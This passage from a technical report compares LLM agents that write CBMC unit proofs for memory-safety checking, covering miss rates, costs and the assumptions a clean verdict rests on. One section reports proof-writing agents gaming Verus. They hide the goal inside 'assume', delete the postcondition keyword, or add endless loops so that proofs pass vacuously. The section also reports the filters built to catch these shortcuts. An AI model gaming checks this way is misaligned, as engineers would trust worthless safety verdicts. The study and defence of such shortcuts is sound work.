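AutoSOUP also differed from Codex in several ways at once. AutoSOUP's prompts run to 1,230 lines and give the model a method for choosing scope, bounds and assumptions. Codex's prompt described a good unit proof but left the method to the agent. Codex spent about ten minutes on each function, while AutoSOUP spent over two hours. AutoSOUP clearly did better than an agent that had to invent its own procedure. An agent with the same written procedure and the same time might have closed much of the gap, but nobody has tested one.

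Later work has not updated these figures. Amusuo (2026) repeats them in an August Purdue University dissertation, *Systematic and Scalable Memory Safety Assurance for Embedded Software Systems*, and cites the Codex result to argue that frontier agents still need systematic verification around them. Amusuo names Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as recent frontier models, but the evaluation tested neither, so its results are weak evidence about what those models can do alone.

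### Why AutoSOUP and Codex missed vulnerabilities

Amusuo and colleagues looked for the cause each time AutoSOUP or Codex failed to expose a vulnerability. They could not do this for Seeker, which produces neither unit proofs nor coverage reports.

| Outcome | AutoSOUP, narrow | AutoSOUP, wide | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 39 | 17 |
| Judged unexploitable | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Unit proof did not compile | 3 | 4 | 6 |
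| Unit proof did not verify the intended function | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CBMC ran out of time or memory | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Scope too small | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Loop bound too low | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong environment model | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| CBMC does not support the kind of error | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Overflow stayed inside a larger structure | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 59 | 60 |

The wide-scope counts add up to 59, so one vulnerability is missing from that column.

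Codex missed 14 vulnerabilities because of a wrong environment model, while AutoSOUP missed two with the narrow scope and none with the wide one. Codex often wrote assumptions that excluded the vulnerable states, a mistake that AutoSOUP's design is meant to prevent. The result supports that design, although the test included only known vulnerabilities.

Resource limits made an even larger difference, accounting for 17 of Codex's misses and one of AutoSOUP's at the narrow scope. Codex often began with large loop bounds, whereas AutoSOUP starts with small ones.

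Widening the scope removed all five misses caused by scope or environment models, but misses with other causes replaced them, and AutoSOUP exposed one fewer error overall. The two CBMC limitations listed under "does not support" involved a leak through a project's own deallocation function and an error that depends on a timer.

Excluding the six vulnerabilities judged unexploitable raises AutoSOUP's narrow-scope score from 40 of 60 to 40 of 54, or 74%. The lower score is more cautious because it doesn't depend on all six judgements being right.

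These misses also differ in how visible they are to an engineer. A unit proof that doesn't compile or finish gives no verdict, so nobody is likely to mistake it for evidence of safety. In the other cases, CBMC can finish without reporting the known error. Leaving out the unexploitable cases, this gives:

| | Exposed | Missed without warning | Share missed without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSOUP, narrow | 40 | 10 | 20% |
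| AutoSOUP, wide | 39 | 9 | 19% |
| Codex | 17 | 19 | 53% |

When AutoSOUP produced a working unit proof for an exploitable vulnerability, the proof missed the vulnerability about one time in five. Codex's working proofs missed it more than half the time.

### What each stage changed

AutoSOUP builds a unit proof in three stages: scope, then loop bounds and missing side effects, then assumptions. Amusuo and colleagues saved each unit proof after each stage and ran CBMC on the saved versions. The table gives averages per unit proof.

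| | After scope | After loop bounds | After assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the component | 210 | 221 | 196 |
| Lines covered | 94.1 | 139.6 | 115.8 |
| Functions in scope | 17.8 | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Properties | 543 | 580 | 539 |
| Properties verified | 412 (76%) | 413 (71%) | 532 (98.6%) |
| Time for the stage | 6 minutes | 40 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Model cost for the stage | $0.30 | $0.74 | $2.60 |

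The loop-bound stage raised coverage by almost half, but the number of verified properties hardly changed. The average number of failing properties rose from about 130 to 167, so the newly reached code mostly produced violations, as one would expect while inputs are still almost arbitrary. In Amusuo and colleagues' counts, CBMC verified 71% of properties at this point and 29% failed, although they write that about 71% fail.

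Adding assumptions then brought the verified share to 98.6%, while average coverage fell by 24 lines, or 17%. The drop is odd because AutoSOUP is supposed to reject any assumption that lowers coverage. Amusuo and colleagues don't explain it.

The averages may cover different sets of unit proofs. Adding assumptions takes longest, so runs for large components were the most likely to hit the 24-hour limit and drop out of the averages. The average component shrank by 25 lines at this stage, which assumptions alone would not cause. But AutoSOUP generally covered a higher share of its smaller components, so losing the large ones should have raised the average share covered, which instead fell from 63% to 59%.

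Some assumptions or stubs may have cut off code that CBMC had reached before. The average number of functions in scope fell by 1.5, which could mean that the model replaced real functions with stubs. If so, part of the rise to 98.6% would be an artefact of the lost coverage.

The lost lines probably account for only a minor part of the drop in failing properties. The components have about 2.6 properties per line, so 24 lines would contain roughly 60, while the number of failing properties fell by 160. Even if every property on the lost lines had been failing, most of the drop would have to come from elsewhere. Coverage before and after for each unit proof would settle the question, but the paper gives only the averages.

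The stage data also can't show which stage exposes vulnerabilities. Amusuo and colleagues measured properties and coverage in successive versions from complete runs, but didn't count the known vulnerabilities each version exposed. They call this an ablation, although they never ran AutoSOUP with a stage removed.

AutoSOUP's assumptions stage accounted for about three quarters of the time and 70% of the model cost. It is also the stage that relies most on a model's judgement.

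### The comparison with experts

Amusuo and colleagues compared AutoSOUP's unit proofs for 20 FreeRTOS functions with those written by the project's engineers. Coverage was similar, and AutoSOUP's proofs were shorter. AutoSOUP used 44 function models and the engineers used 76. The difference comes from the simplest stubs, which place no condition on their return values. AutoSOUP wrote 23 of these and the engineers wrote 58. The number of stubs that restrict a return value was almost the same, at 19 for AutoSOUP and 18 for the engineers.

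Similar assumptions and coverage make AutoSOUP's proofs easier for an engineer to review, but they don't show that the proofs find as many errors as the experts' proofs. The FreeRTOS comparison included no known vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether AutoSOUP or the experts would have caught more. The experts' proofs are also an imperfect standard, because they missed six of the 11 vulnerabilities in the earlier FreeRTOS test.

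AutoSOUP can also be compared with the 2,005 mostly human-written proofs that Kolyakov and colleagues collected. Of these, 97.2% finished within the resource limits, and median coverage was 98%. At the narrow scope, AutoSOUP's completion rate is close to theirs for the vulnerable functions but well below it for the random ones. Its covered lines make up 86% of the total for the vulnerable functions and 82% for the random ones. The comparison favours the collected proofs because projects had already selected and repaired them, while AutoSOUP's completion rates include its failed runs. Its coverage figures, however, come only from successful runs.

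### Open-weight models

Amusuo and colleagues also ran AutoSOUP with two open-weight models on 37 RIOT and Contiki-NG functions. It completed a unit proof for 29 functions (78%) with GLM-5 and for 18 (49%) with MiniMax M2.5. With gpt-5.3-codex, it completed unit proofs for 93% of functions, but that run covered the full set of 57.

GLM-5 cost $4.90 per unit proof, compared with $3 for gpt-5.3-codex, and took more than 12 hours on average. MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.70 but failed on half of the functions.

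A weaker model that approves more bad assumptions in the unit proofs it finishes is more dangerous than one that fails to produce a working proof, which wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. The published results don't show whether the two open-weight models approve more bad assumptions, because they don't include a count of the known vulnerabilities exposed with either one.

### BMC-Agent against established verifiers

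Sun and colleagues first ran BMC-Agent on tasks from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. In each task, the tool must determine whether any execution can reach a call to a designated error function. This tests the search for a faulty execution, but not memory safety. BMC-Agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with CBMC as the default model checker.

On 27 tasks from AWS's C library, BMC-Agent got the same results as plain CBMC. Both proved 18 of the 20 safe programs safe, found all seven errors, and left the same two tasks undecided. The programs were small enough for BMC-Agent to include every called function, so CBMC received almost the same formula in both cases.

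The next set contained 29 Linux driver programs, some of them more than a megabyte of C. Each has a reachable error.

| Tool | Errors reached, of 29 | Wrongly declared safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| BMC-Agent with ESBMC | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| CPAchecker | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| ESBMC | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| CBMC | 10 | 0 | 19 |

BMC-Agent with CBMC reached all ten errors that CBMC reached alone, and eight more. Both used the same checker, so the gain must come from how BMC-Agent divided and configured the work. BMC-Agent reached five more errors in total than CPAchecker, the best tool without a language model, though CPAchecker reached some that BMC-Agent did not. CPAchecker simplifies the program and refines the simplification when it produces a false counterexample.

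Every driver program in this set contains a reachable error, so these results can't show how often BMC-Agent would raise a false alarm on a safe driver or whether it could prove one safe.

Better contracts probably don't explain the gain, because BMC-Agent's contracts were competitive with those of existing tools but not better. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues used BMC-Agent only to write specifications for 251 C programs, and the deductive verifier Frama-C/WP did the checking. BMC-Agent succeeded on 209 programs, while AutoSpec, a specialised specification generator using the same model, succeeded on 219. Of 120 Java programs, BMC-Agent solved 112 and its specialised competitor solved 116.

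### BMC-Agent against a model that reasons alone

Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent with FM-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system written by AI. FM-Agent relies on a language model for most of its reasoning about correctness. Human reviewers confirmed 21 of BMC-Agent's 43 final candidate bugs (49%) and 20 of FM-Agent's 120 (17%). A reviewer would read about two reports per confirmed bug with BMC-Agent and six with FM-Agent.

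BMC-Agent's total of 21 counts violated properties, while FM-Agent's total of 20 counts functions, which makes the totals harder to compare. Counted by function, FM-Agent's total is higher, at 20 to BMC-Agent's 13. Sun and colleagues also themselves judged the reports from both systems, one of which is their own.

The two systems found different kinds of bug.

| Kind of bug | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
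|---|---|---|
| Overflow, truncation or invalid shift | 13 | 11 |
| Out-of-bounds access or invalid pointer | 7 | 2 |
| Broken interface contract or wrong order of operations | 0 | 6 |
| Unchecked field in a packet | 1 | 1 |

BMC-Agent did considerably better on out-of-bounds accesses and invalid pointers. It confirmed none of the bugs in the third row, such as a sound driver returning success after part of the playback has failed. CBMC's built-in checks don't cover such errors, so a contract would have to state the intended behaviour.

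Only four functions appear in both sets of results. Excluding the third row, FM-Agent found bugs in 14 functions, ten of which are absent from BMC-Agent's confirmed results. BMC-Agent therefore missed many bugs even of the kinds it can find.

The small overlap gives a rough idea of how many such functions exist. If two searches are independent, the total is approximately the product of their finds divided by the overlap:

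**13 × 14 / 4 ≈ 45 functions**

Together, the systems found bugs in 23. The searches are not really independent, since each system favours different bugs, which tends to make the estimate too high. An overlap of four is also too small to make the estimate precise. Still, the estimate gives little reason to think that BMC-Agent had found most of the bugs in VibeOS.

### How much the configuration agent contributes

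Sun and colleagues repeated part of the VibeOS test with a fixed configuration instead of letting agents choose one for each function. They used the same 47 functions as in the tests without replay or the realism audit. Candidates fell from 26 to 6, and confirmed findings fell from 11 to 2.

This supports the claim that per-function configuration matters, but the change removed the choice of checks, the bounds and time limits, and the advice on which callees to include, all at once. The choice of checks may account for much of the loss. BMC-Agent treats integer overflow checks as optional, and 13 of its 21 VibeOS findings concern numeric errors. If the fixed configuration left those checks off, CBMC could not report such errors whatever the bounds or scope. A fixed configuration with every check on would have been a useful comparison. It might recover the lost findings, but with the extra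 noise that the agent is meant to avoid.

### Fixes that maintainers accepted

Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes to Linux based on BMC-Agent's findings, and maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026. This is the best outside confirmation of the tool's reports, because the maintainers reviewed the patches independently of the researchers, who would otherwise be judging their own tool.

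None of the 14 fixes is described as correcting an invalid memory access. Most concern drivers that mishandle clocks or power management after an operation fails, for example by switching off a clock even though the device has not suspended. One removes a redundant clean-up step in a network driver. These are real defects in widely used code, but they provide little evidence about memory-safety verification.

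Results from eleven other projects are closer to that subject. Sun and colleagues confirmed 68 defects in those projects by reading the source, usually with a test program that reproduced the fault in C or C++ code. Nearly half were in the bootloader U-Boot, many of them in code that parses file systems. The maintainers of jq, a tool for processing JSON data, fixed two defects and published a security advisory for each.

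### Time and money

| System | Work measured | Average time | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSOUP, narrow scope | One unit proof, vulnerable functions | 2.2 hours | $3.00 |
| AutoSOUP, wide scope | One unit proof, vulnerable functions | 6.1 hours | $5.90 |
| AutoSOUP, narrow scope | One unit proof, random functions | 45 minutes | $1.80 |
| Codex | One unit proof, vulnerable functions | 10 minutes | $0.80 |
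| BMC-Agent | One VibeOS function | 85 seconds | about $0.15 |

The AutoSOUP and Codex averages include only successful runs, so the cost per usable result is somewhat higher. Sun and colleagues had cost records for 43% of BMC-Agent's model calls and assumed that the rest cost the same on average. They estimated a total of about $90 for all 600 functions, or a little over $4 per confirmed bug.

BMC-Agent analysed every function in the VibeOS modules, including many short ones, while AutoSOUP spent most of its effort turning failed checks into assumptions for larger components. BMC-Agent's much lower cost per function therefore doesn't mean it is the more efficient system.

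Amusuo and colleagues compare their costs with AWS's figure of one person-month for 1,500 lines. At the narrow scope, one AutoSOUP process running 24 hours a day would cover roughly 1,200 lines a day, about as many as the earlier study of hand-written proofs estimated one engineer could cover in a working day. AutoSOUP's advantage is that a team can run many processes at once for a few dollars each. But neither paper measures how long people need to read the resulting assumptions and error reports, which may well become the main expense.

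### What known bugs can show about a clean verdict

A unit proof needs to include only one execution that triggers a known error to expose it. A clean verdict is reliable only if the proof would have included at least one such execution for every error the component might contain, which is much harder to test.

In case studies by Shanmuganathan and colleagues, their agent exposed all three historical assertion failures in curl and libuv. It also built harnesses for the repaired versions. CBMC proved the libuv assertion safe but returned "unknown" for both curl functions.

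AutoSOUP's miss rate of one in five also doesn't give the chance that a clean verdict is wrong. That chance depends on how common errors are. Let *p* be the share of components with an error and *m* the chance that AutoSOUP misses it, and suppose that components without errors always get a clean verdict. Then:

**P(error | clean verdict) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)**

With *m* at 0.2, about 2% of clean verdicts would be wrong if one component in ten had an error, and about 17% if half of them did. We can't estimate *p* from Amusuo and colleagues' test, because all 57 functions contained a known error by design, or from the random functions, because nobody knows which of them are safe.

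The miss rate may also be higher in ordinary use. As in the study of hand-written proofs, the researchers chose entry points they knew were affected. All 60 vulnerabilities and their fixes were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. And errors people have already found are probably easier to find than those that remain.

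## What the checker decides and what is taken on trust

Amusuo and colleagues point out that a clean verdict holds only within the unit proof's scope, loop bounds and assumptions, whether an expert or AutoSOUP wrote the proof. The verdict's value depends on who has checked that those limits fit the real program. In the table, "nobody" means that neither paper describes a check.

| What a clean verdict depends on | Who decides in AutoSOUP | Who decides in BMC-Agent |
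|---|---|---|
| No inserted check can fail in the encoded program | Solver | Solver |
| The right checks are on | Fixed settings | Model, for optional checks |
| Loop bounds are high enough | Model | Model |
| The unit proof compiles and calls the entry point | Compiler and a program | Compiler and a program |
| Macros and type widths match the product | Nobody | Nobody |
| Executions reach the code | Program, from line coverage | Program, but only if CBMC had nothing to check |
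| Some state satisfies the assumptions | Program, from line coverage | Solver, for later changes to a contract |
| Callers meet the assumptions | Model | Solver, at the calls it knows about |
| The list of callers is complete | Nobody | Nobody |
| Stubs cover the callee's effects | Program, if a gap in coverage shows | Solver, for effects the contract states |
| CBMC translates and solves correctly | Nobody | Nobody |

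The solver considers every value the formula allows, so nobody has to trust a language model about whether an inserted check can fail. The other entries concern whether CBMC received the right formula.

BMC-Agent's model can leave off the checks for integer overflow, lossy type conversions or out-of-bounds pointer arithmetic, and the verdict does not show whether that choice was wrong. In both systems, the verdict also does not show that a model has set a loop bound too low, unless unwinding assertions are on.

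Ordinary code builds BMC-Agent's harnesses, but a model sometimes has to repair them. In the VibeOS test, 546 of 600 harnesses compiled at the first attempt, and an agent rebuilt 53 of the other 54. Sun and colleagues don't describe any check that a rebuilt harness allows the same inputs as the original. They also add invariants from a "verification knowledge base" to the harnesses, and they don't list any check on those invariants.

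A unit proof can be compiled with different settings from the software that ships. If a program allocates `count * 4` bytes and `count` is 2³⁰, the multiplication wraps around to 0 with a 32-bit `size_t` but not with a 64-bit one. CBMC could therefore miss an overflow on a 32-bit device if it uses the type widths of a 64-bit server. Amusuo and colleagues ran their tests on servers and don't report which widths they set.

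BMC-Agent rejects a success if no conditions were checked, but this rule may not catch a contradictory precondition, because CBMC can still generate conditions that no execution reaches. BMC-Agent's `assert(0)` test would catch the contradiction, but Sun and colleagues describe that test only for later changes to a contract.

Both systems can compare an assumption only with the callers in their call graphs, which may be incomplete.

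The last difficulty with stubs is that they can omit writes the real function makes. AutoSOUP looks for a missing write when the omission keeps CBMC from reaching a line, so it can overlook one that affects only a value. BMC-Agent has the solver check the real function against its postcondition, but the contract notation that Sun and colleagues show has no clause listing the memory a function may change. A contract that doesn't mention an update to a global variable could therefore be true of the function and still produce a misleading stub.

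Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust, has a safer default. When a function receives a reference through which it can modify a structure, Verus assumes that any field may have changed unless the function's postcondition rules it out (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, 2026). Forgetting to describe an effect therefore tends to make a proof fail, whereas a CBMC stub that does nothing can make a proof pass.

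### Combining results for single functions

Suppose a function f calls a function g, whose contract has precondition P and postcondition Q. An engineer can check them separately:

- **g alone:** every execution that starts in a state satisfying P passes all checks, and if it returns, the final state satisfies Q.
- **f with a stub for g:** the stub asserts P, gives arbitrary values to all memory that g may change, and then assumes Q. No check fails.

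The separate checks of f and g also cover the two functions running together. The stub doesn't affect the check of f before the first call to g, so that check shows that P holds when a real execution reaches the call. The check of g then shows that g makes no invalid access and returns in a state satisfying Q. The stub allows that state, so the check of f also covers what f does next. The same argument applies to every later call.

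Sun and colleagues add that the check of g must cover every execution that its callers can cause. A loop bound can easily break this condition. If g copies `n` bytes and CBMC unrolls its loop 20 times, a caller can pass `n = 100` and still satisfy a precondition that requires only `n` writable bytes. Without unwinding assertions, the checks of g and its caller both pass even though CBMC never examined the later writes. Adding `n < 20` to the precondition would make the assertion in the stub fail for this caller.

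The two checks must also cover the same properties. If BMC-Agent checks f but not g for integer overflow, the combined result does not rule out overflows in g.

The running example shows how an assertion at the call replaces trust. The unit proof for `process_record` assumed `n <= 9` in a stub, where CBMC could not test it against the real program. In a unit proof for `caller`, the same condition becomes an assertion:

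```c
extern size_t count;

void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {       /* stub */
    __CPROVER_assert(count <= 9, "count is at most 9");
    __CPROVER_assert(__CPROVER_w_ok(dst, 10), "ten writable bytes");
    __CPROVER_havoc_object(dst);
}
```

If the harness lets `count` be 10, CBMC reports a failure. Since `caller` doesn't set `count`, its unit proof also needs the precondition `count <= 9`, which its callers must then satisfy. The same requirement passes up the call chain until it reaches the code that sets `count`, where the solver can check it, or a public function with unknown callers.

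BMC-Agent checks many functions in parallel, so it may check a caller before it changes a callee's contract. Strengthening the callee's postcondition is safe because the caller has already passed with a more permissive stub. Strengthening the precondition, however, adds an obligation that the caller's earlier check did not include. The published pseudocode reruns only the function that produced the counterexample, so the guarantee for its callers depends on the solver check of the new clause at the observed calls.

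AutoSOUP doesn't combine its results. Amusuo and colleagues leave that to future work, though an engineer could turn the assumptions in its harnesses into contracts by hand.

### Errors outside CBMC's model

Some errors don't violate any property that CBMC checks, even if every choice in the unit proof is right. Such errors account for four of the ten known vulnerabilities that AutoSOUP missed without warning with the narrow scope, and six of the nine with the wide scope. A better language model would not prevent these misses unless it also added checks or richer stubs.

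Most of them involved a write that overflows one field of a structure and lands in another:

```c
struct user {
    char name[8];
    int  is_admin;
} u;

memcpy(u.name, input, 12);     /* no error reported */
u.name[8] = 'x';               /* error reported */
```

The structure is 12 bytes long, and CBMC's check on `memcpy` requires only that 12 bytes starting at `u.name` are writable. The direct array access fails because CBMC compares its index with the length of the array. An engineer can make CBMC check the array's length for `memcpy` too by asserting, before the copy, that the copy length is at most `sizeof(u.name)`.

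CBMC can miss use-after-free errors in programs with custom deallocators. It treats a heap object as dead after a call to `free`, but embedded systems often return memory to a pool of their own. If `pool_put(p)` only marks a block as available, CBMC still treats the object as valid and doesn't report a later access through `p`. Replacing the pool's functions with stubs that call `malloc` and `free` would expose such errors and let CBMC's leak check work.

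Finding errors that depend on time requires a similar model. Kolyakov and colleagues describe how the developers of Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, replaced the system clock with a model and asserted that the timestamps never decrease.

Shared memory is harder to handle because another task can change a value between a check and its use:

```c
if (count <= 9)
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= count; ++i)
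        dst[i] = 0;
```

When the code runs sequentially, `count` stays at or below 9 and every write is valid. If an interrupt handler sets `count` to 50 during the loop, the writes run past the buffer. Amusuo and colleagues exclude programs in which tasks share memory and can race, because standard bounded model checkers assume sequential execution. They don't describe a test for such races. The exclusion matters for the systems they studied, since operating systems routinely share data between tasks and interrupt handlers.

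### How far the checker itself can be trusted

A clean verdict also depends on the software correctly translating C into a formula and solving it. Tests by Sun and colleagues provide a little evidence about how often verifiers are wrong. Across the AWS and Linux driver programs, ESBMC running alone declared 14 programs safe and was wrong about one, a driver called `megaraid_mm`. It was using k-induction, a method that tries to extend bounded results to loops of any length. ESBMC also reported errors in three of the 20 safe AWS programs, and CPAchecker did so in one.

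CBMC made no such mistakes. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the sample is small and the programs come from a public collection that developers can test their tools on.

When a solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, it can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program can check. The certificate reduces the need to trust the solver but doesn't show that the formula represents the C program correctly. Verifiers can also export witnesses, which record a counterexample or a set of invariants for another tool to check. Neither the AutoSOUP paper nor the BMC-Agent paper describes using certificates or witnesses for clean verdicts.

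Running a second checker on the same unit proof is a simpler safeguard, and BMC-Agent already supports both CBMC and ESBMC. If the results differ, at least one needs investigation, but matching results may still depend on the same bad assumption in the unit proof.

For now, bad unit proofs are probably a greater danger than bugs in CBMC. Amusuo and colleagues attributed AutoSOUP's misses to the tool's own choices, resource limits and known gaps in CBMC's modeling, and none to a wrong answer from the solver.

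### Agents that assume what they should prove

Agents that write proofs for Verus can make a difficult proof pass in a similar way. They can use commands such as `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a fact without proof, or they can mark a function `external_body`, which makes Verus trust the function's contract without checking its body.

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, found such shortcuts while generating training data, especially from smaller models. One model put the result it had to prove inside an `assume`. Another deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so Verus read them as preconditions. A third added an endless loop before the end of a function, so everything after the loop held trivially because no execution reached it. An endless loop can have the same effect in CBMC when unwinding assertions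 are off.

Di and colleagues reject these proofs with a program that compares the specification before and after the model's work and looks for added assumptions. They write that without this filter, training would teach the model to cheat more and more. Verus itself now requires evidence that loops end.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) uses similar checks, which also catch an `assume` hidden in a macro or an `admit` imported under another name. The checks reject only new trust markers, because the original task may contain legitimate ones about hardware or libraries. The agent also works under a separate user account and cannot merge its own proof. A gatekeeper program merges the proof after it passes the checks and a second model accepts it.

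Antoneac and colleagues allow assumptions but try to reduce their number. They had Claude verify a doubly linked list, and over four phases the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11. The remaining 11 all concerned the link between the chain of pointers and the abstract sequence it represents. With these in place, Verus reported 45 successful verifications and no errors. The count is a useful record of unfinished work, but it doesn't measure risk, since a single `assume(false)` can invalidate a whole proof.

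A ban on new assumptions works for these Verus tasks because the program and the theorem are fixed before the agent starts. Any new assumption weakens the theorem, and a filter can find the assumption by comparing the result with the original.

A unit proof has no such original, because the model writes part of the statement that CBMC checks. AutoSOUP forbids extra preconditions only in its first harness. Its finished unit proofs average 3.4 models of variables, up from fewer than 0.1 before the assumptions stage. Forbidding extra preconditions at every stage would bring back the spurious counterexamples that those assumptions remove. A filter could find the line `n <= 9`, but whether that line is justified depends on the surrounding program.

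Strelbytska and colleagues face this problem when they translate specifications from TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, into Verus. Some properties hold only with extra assumptions, and they write that it remains difficult to decide which assumptions are fair to add.

A proof can also be worthless even when the agent doesn't cheat. In one of their examples, the specification describes a protocol for choosing a leader, and the agent proved that two nodes never lead in the same term. But an error in the specification prevents any node from becoming a candidate in a cluster of two or more, so the property is true only because no election can take place.

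Parts of the Verus approach would still help with unit proofs. A program can stop the model from changing the code under verification or the inserted checks. It can also list every new assumption and require, for each one, a reason and a record of who or what accepted that reason.

### Testing a suspicious clean verdict

The quickest test is to add `assert(0)` after the call to the entry point. CBMC should report a failure. If it still reports success, no execution reaches that line. The cause may be a contradictory assumption, a low loop bound or a function that never returns. Moving the assertion earlier helps locate the cause.

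A more specific assertion can test whether the unit proof includes the values that matter:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i) {
    assert(i != 9);                /* should fail */
    dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}
```

CBMC reaches the tenth pass and the assertion fails, as it should, when the assumption is `n <= 9` and the bound is 11. CBMC reports success when the assumption is `n == 0` or the bound is 6, even though line coverage is complete in both of these cases.

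Low coverage is a reason to inspect a unit proof, but it often has a harmless explanation. Of the 124 proofs in which Kolyakov and colleagues found coverage below 50%, 63 were deliberately limited to a narrow case. In another 46, coverage was low because of how the tool counted lines. For example, it included functions that the proof could not reach.

Putting a known bug back tests the whole unit proof at once. Suppose developers fix `process_record` by changing `i <= n` to `i < n`, which makes it safe for `n` up to 10. If the unit proof still assumes `n <= 9`, CBMC will report nothing when an engineer restores the old comparison. With `n <= 10` and a bound of at least 11, CBMC reports the write to `dst[10]`. When no old bug is available, an engineer can make one by removing a length check or shortening a buffer by one byte. If CBMC misses the bug, the unit proof definitely has a gap, but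 catching it doesn't show that the proof would expose other bugs.

An engineer can also remove the assumptions one at a time and rerun CBMC. If CBMC still reports no violation, the assumption was unnecessary for these checks and can be removed for good. It should not be restored before the next one is tested, because two assumptions may exclude the same error, and the error would stay hidden as long as either was in place. If CBMC reports a violation, the counterexample gives a concrete state that the assumption had excluded, and the engineer can look for a caller that produces it.

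CBMC took an average of 138 seconds on AutoSOUP's narrow-scope unit proofs, so testing three or four assumptions by removing each in turn and rerunning CBMC would usually take under ten minutes. It could take longer if removing an assumption makes the formula much harder to solve.
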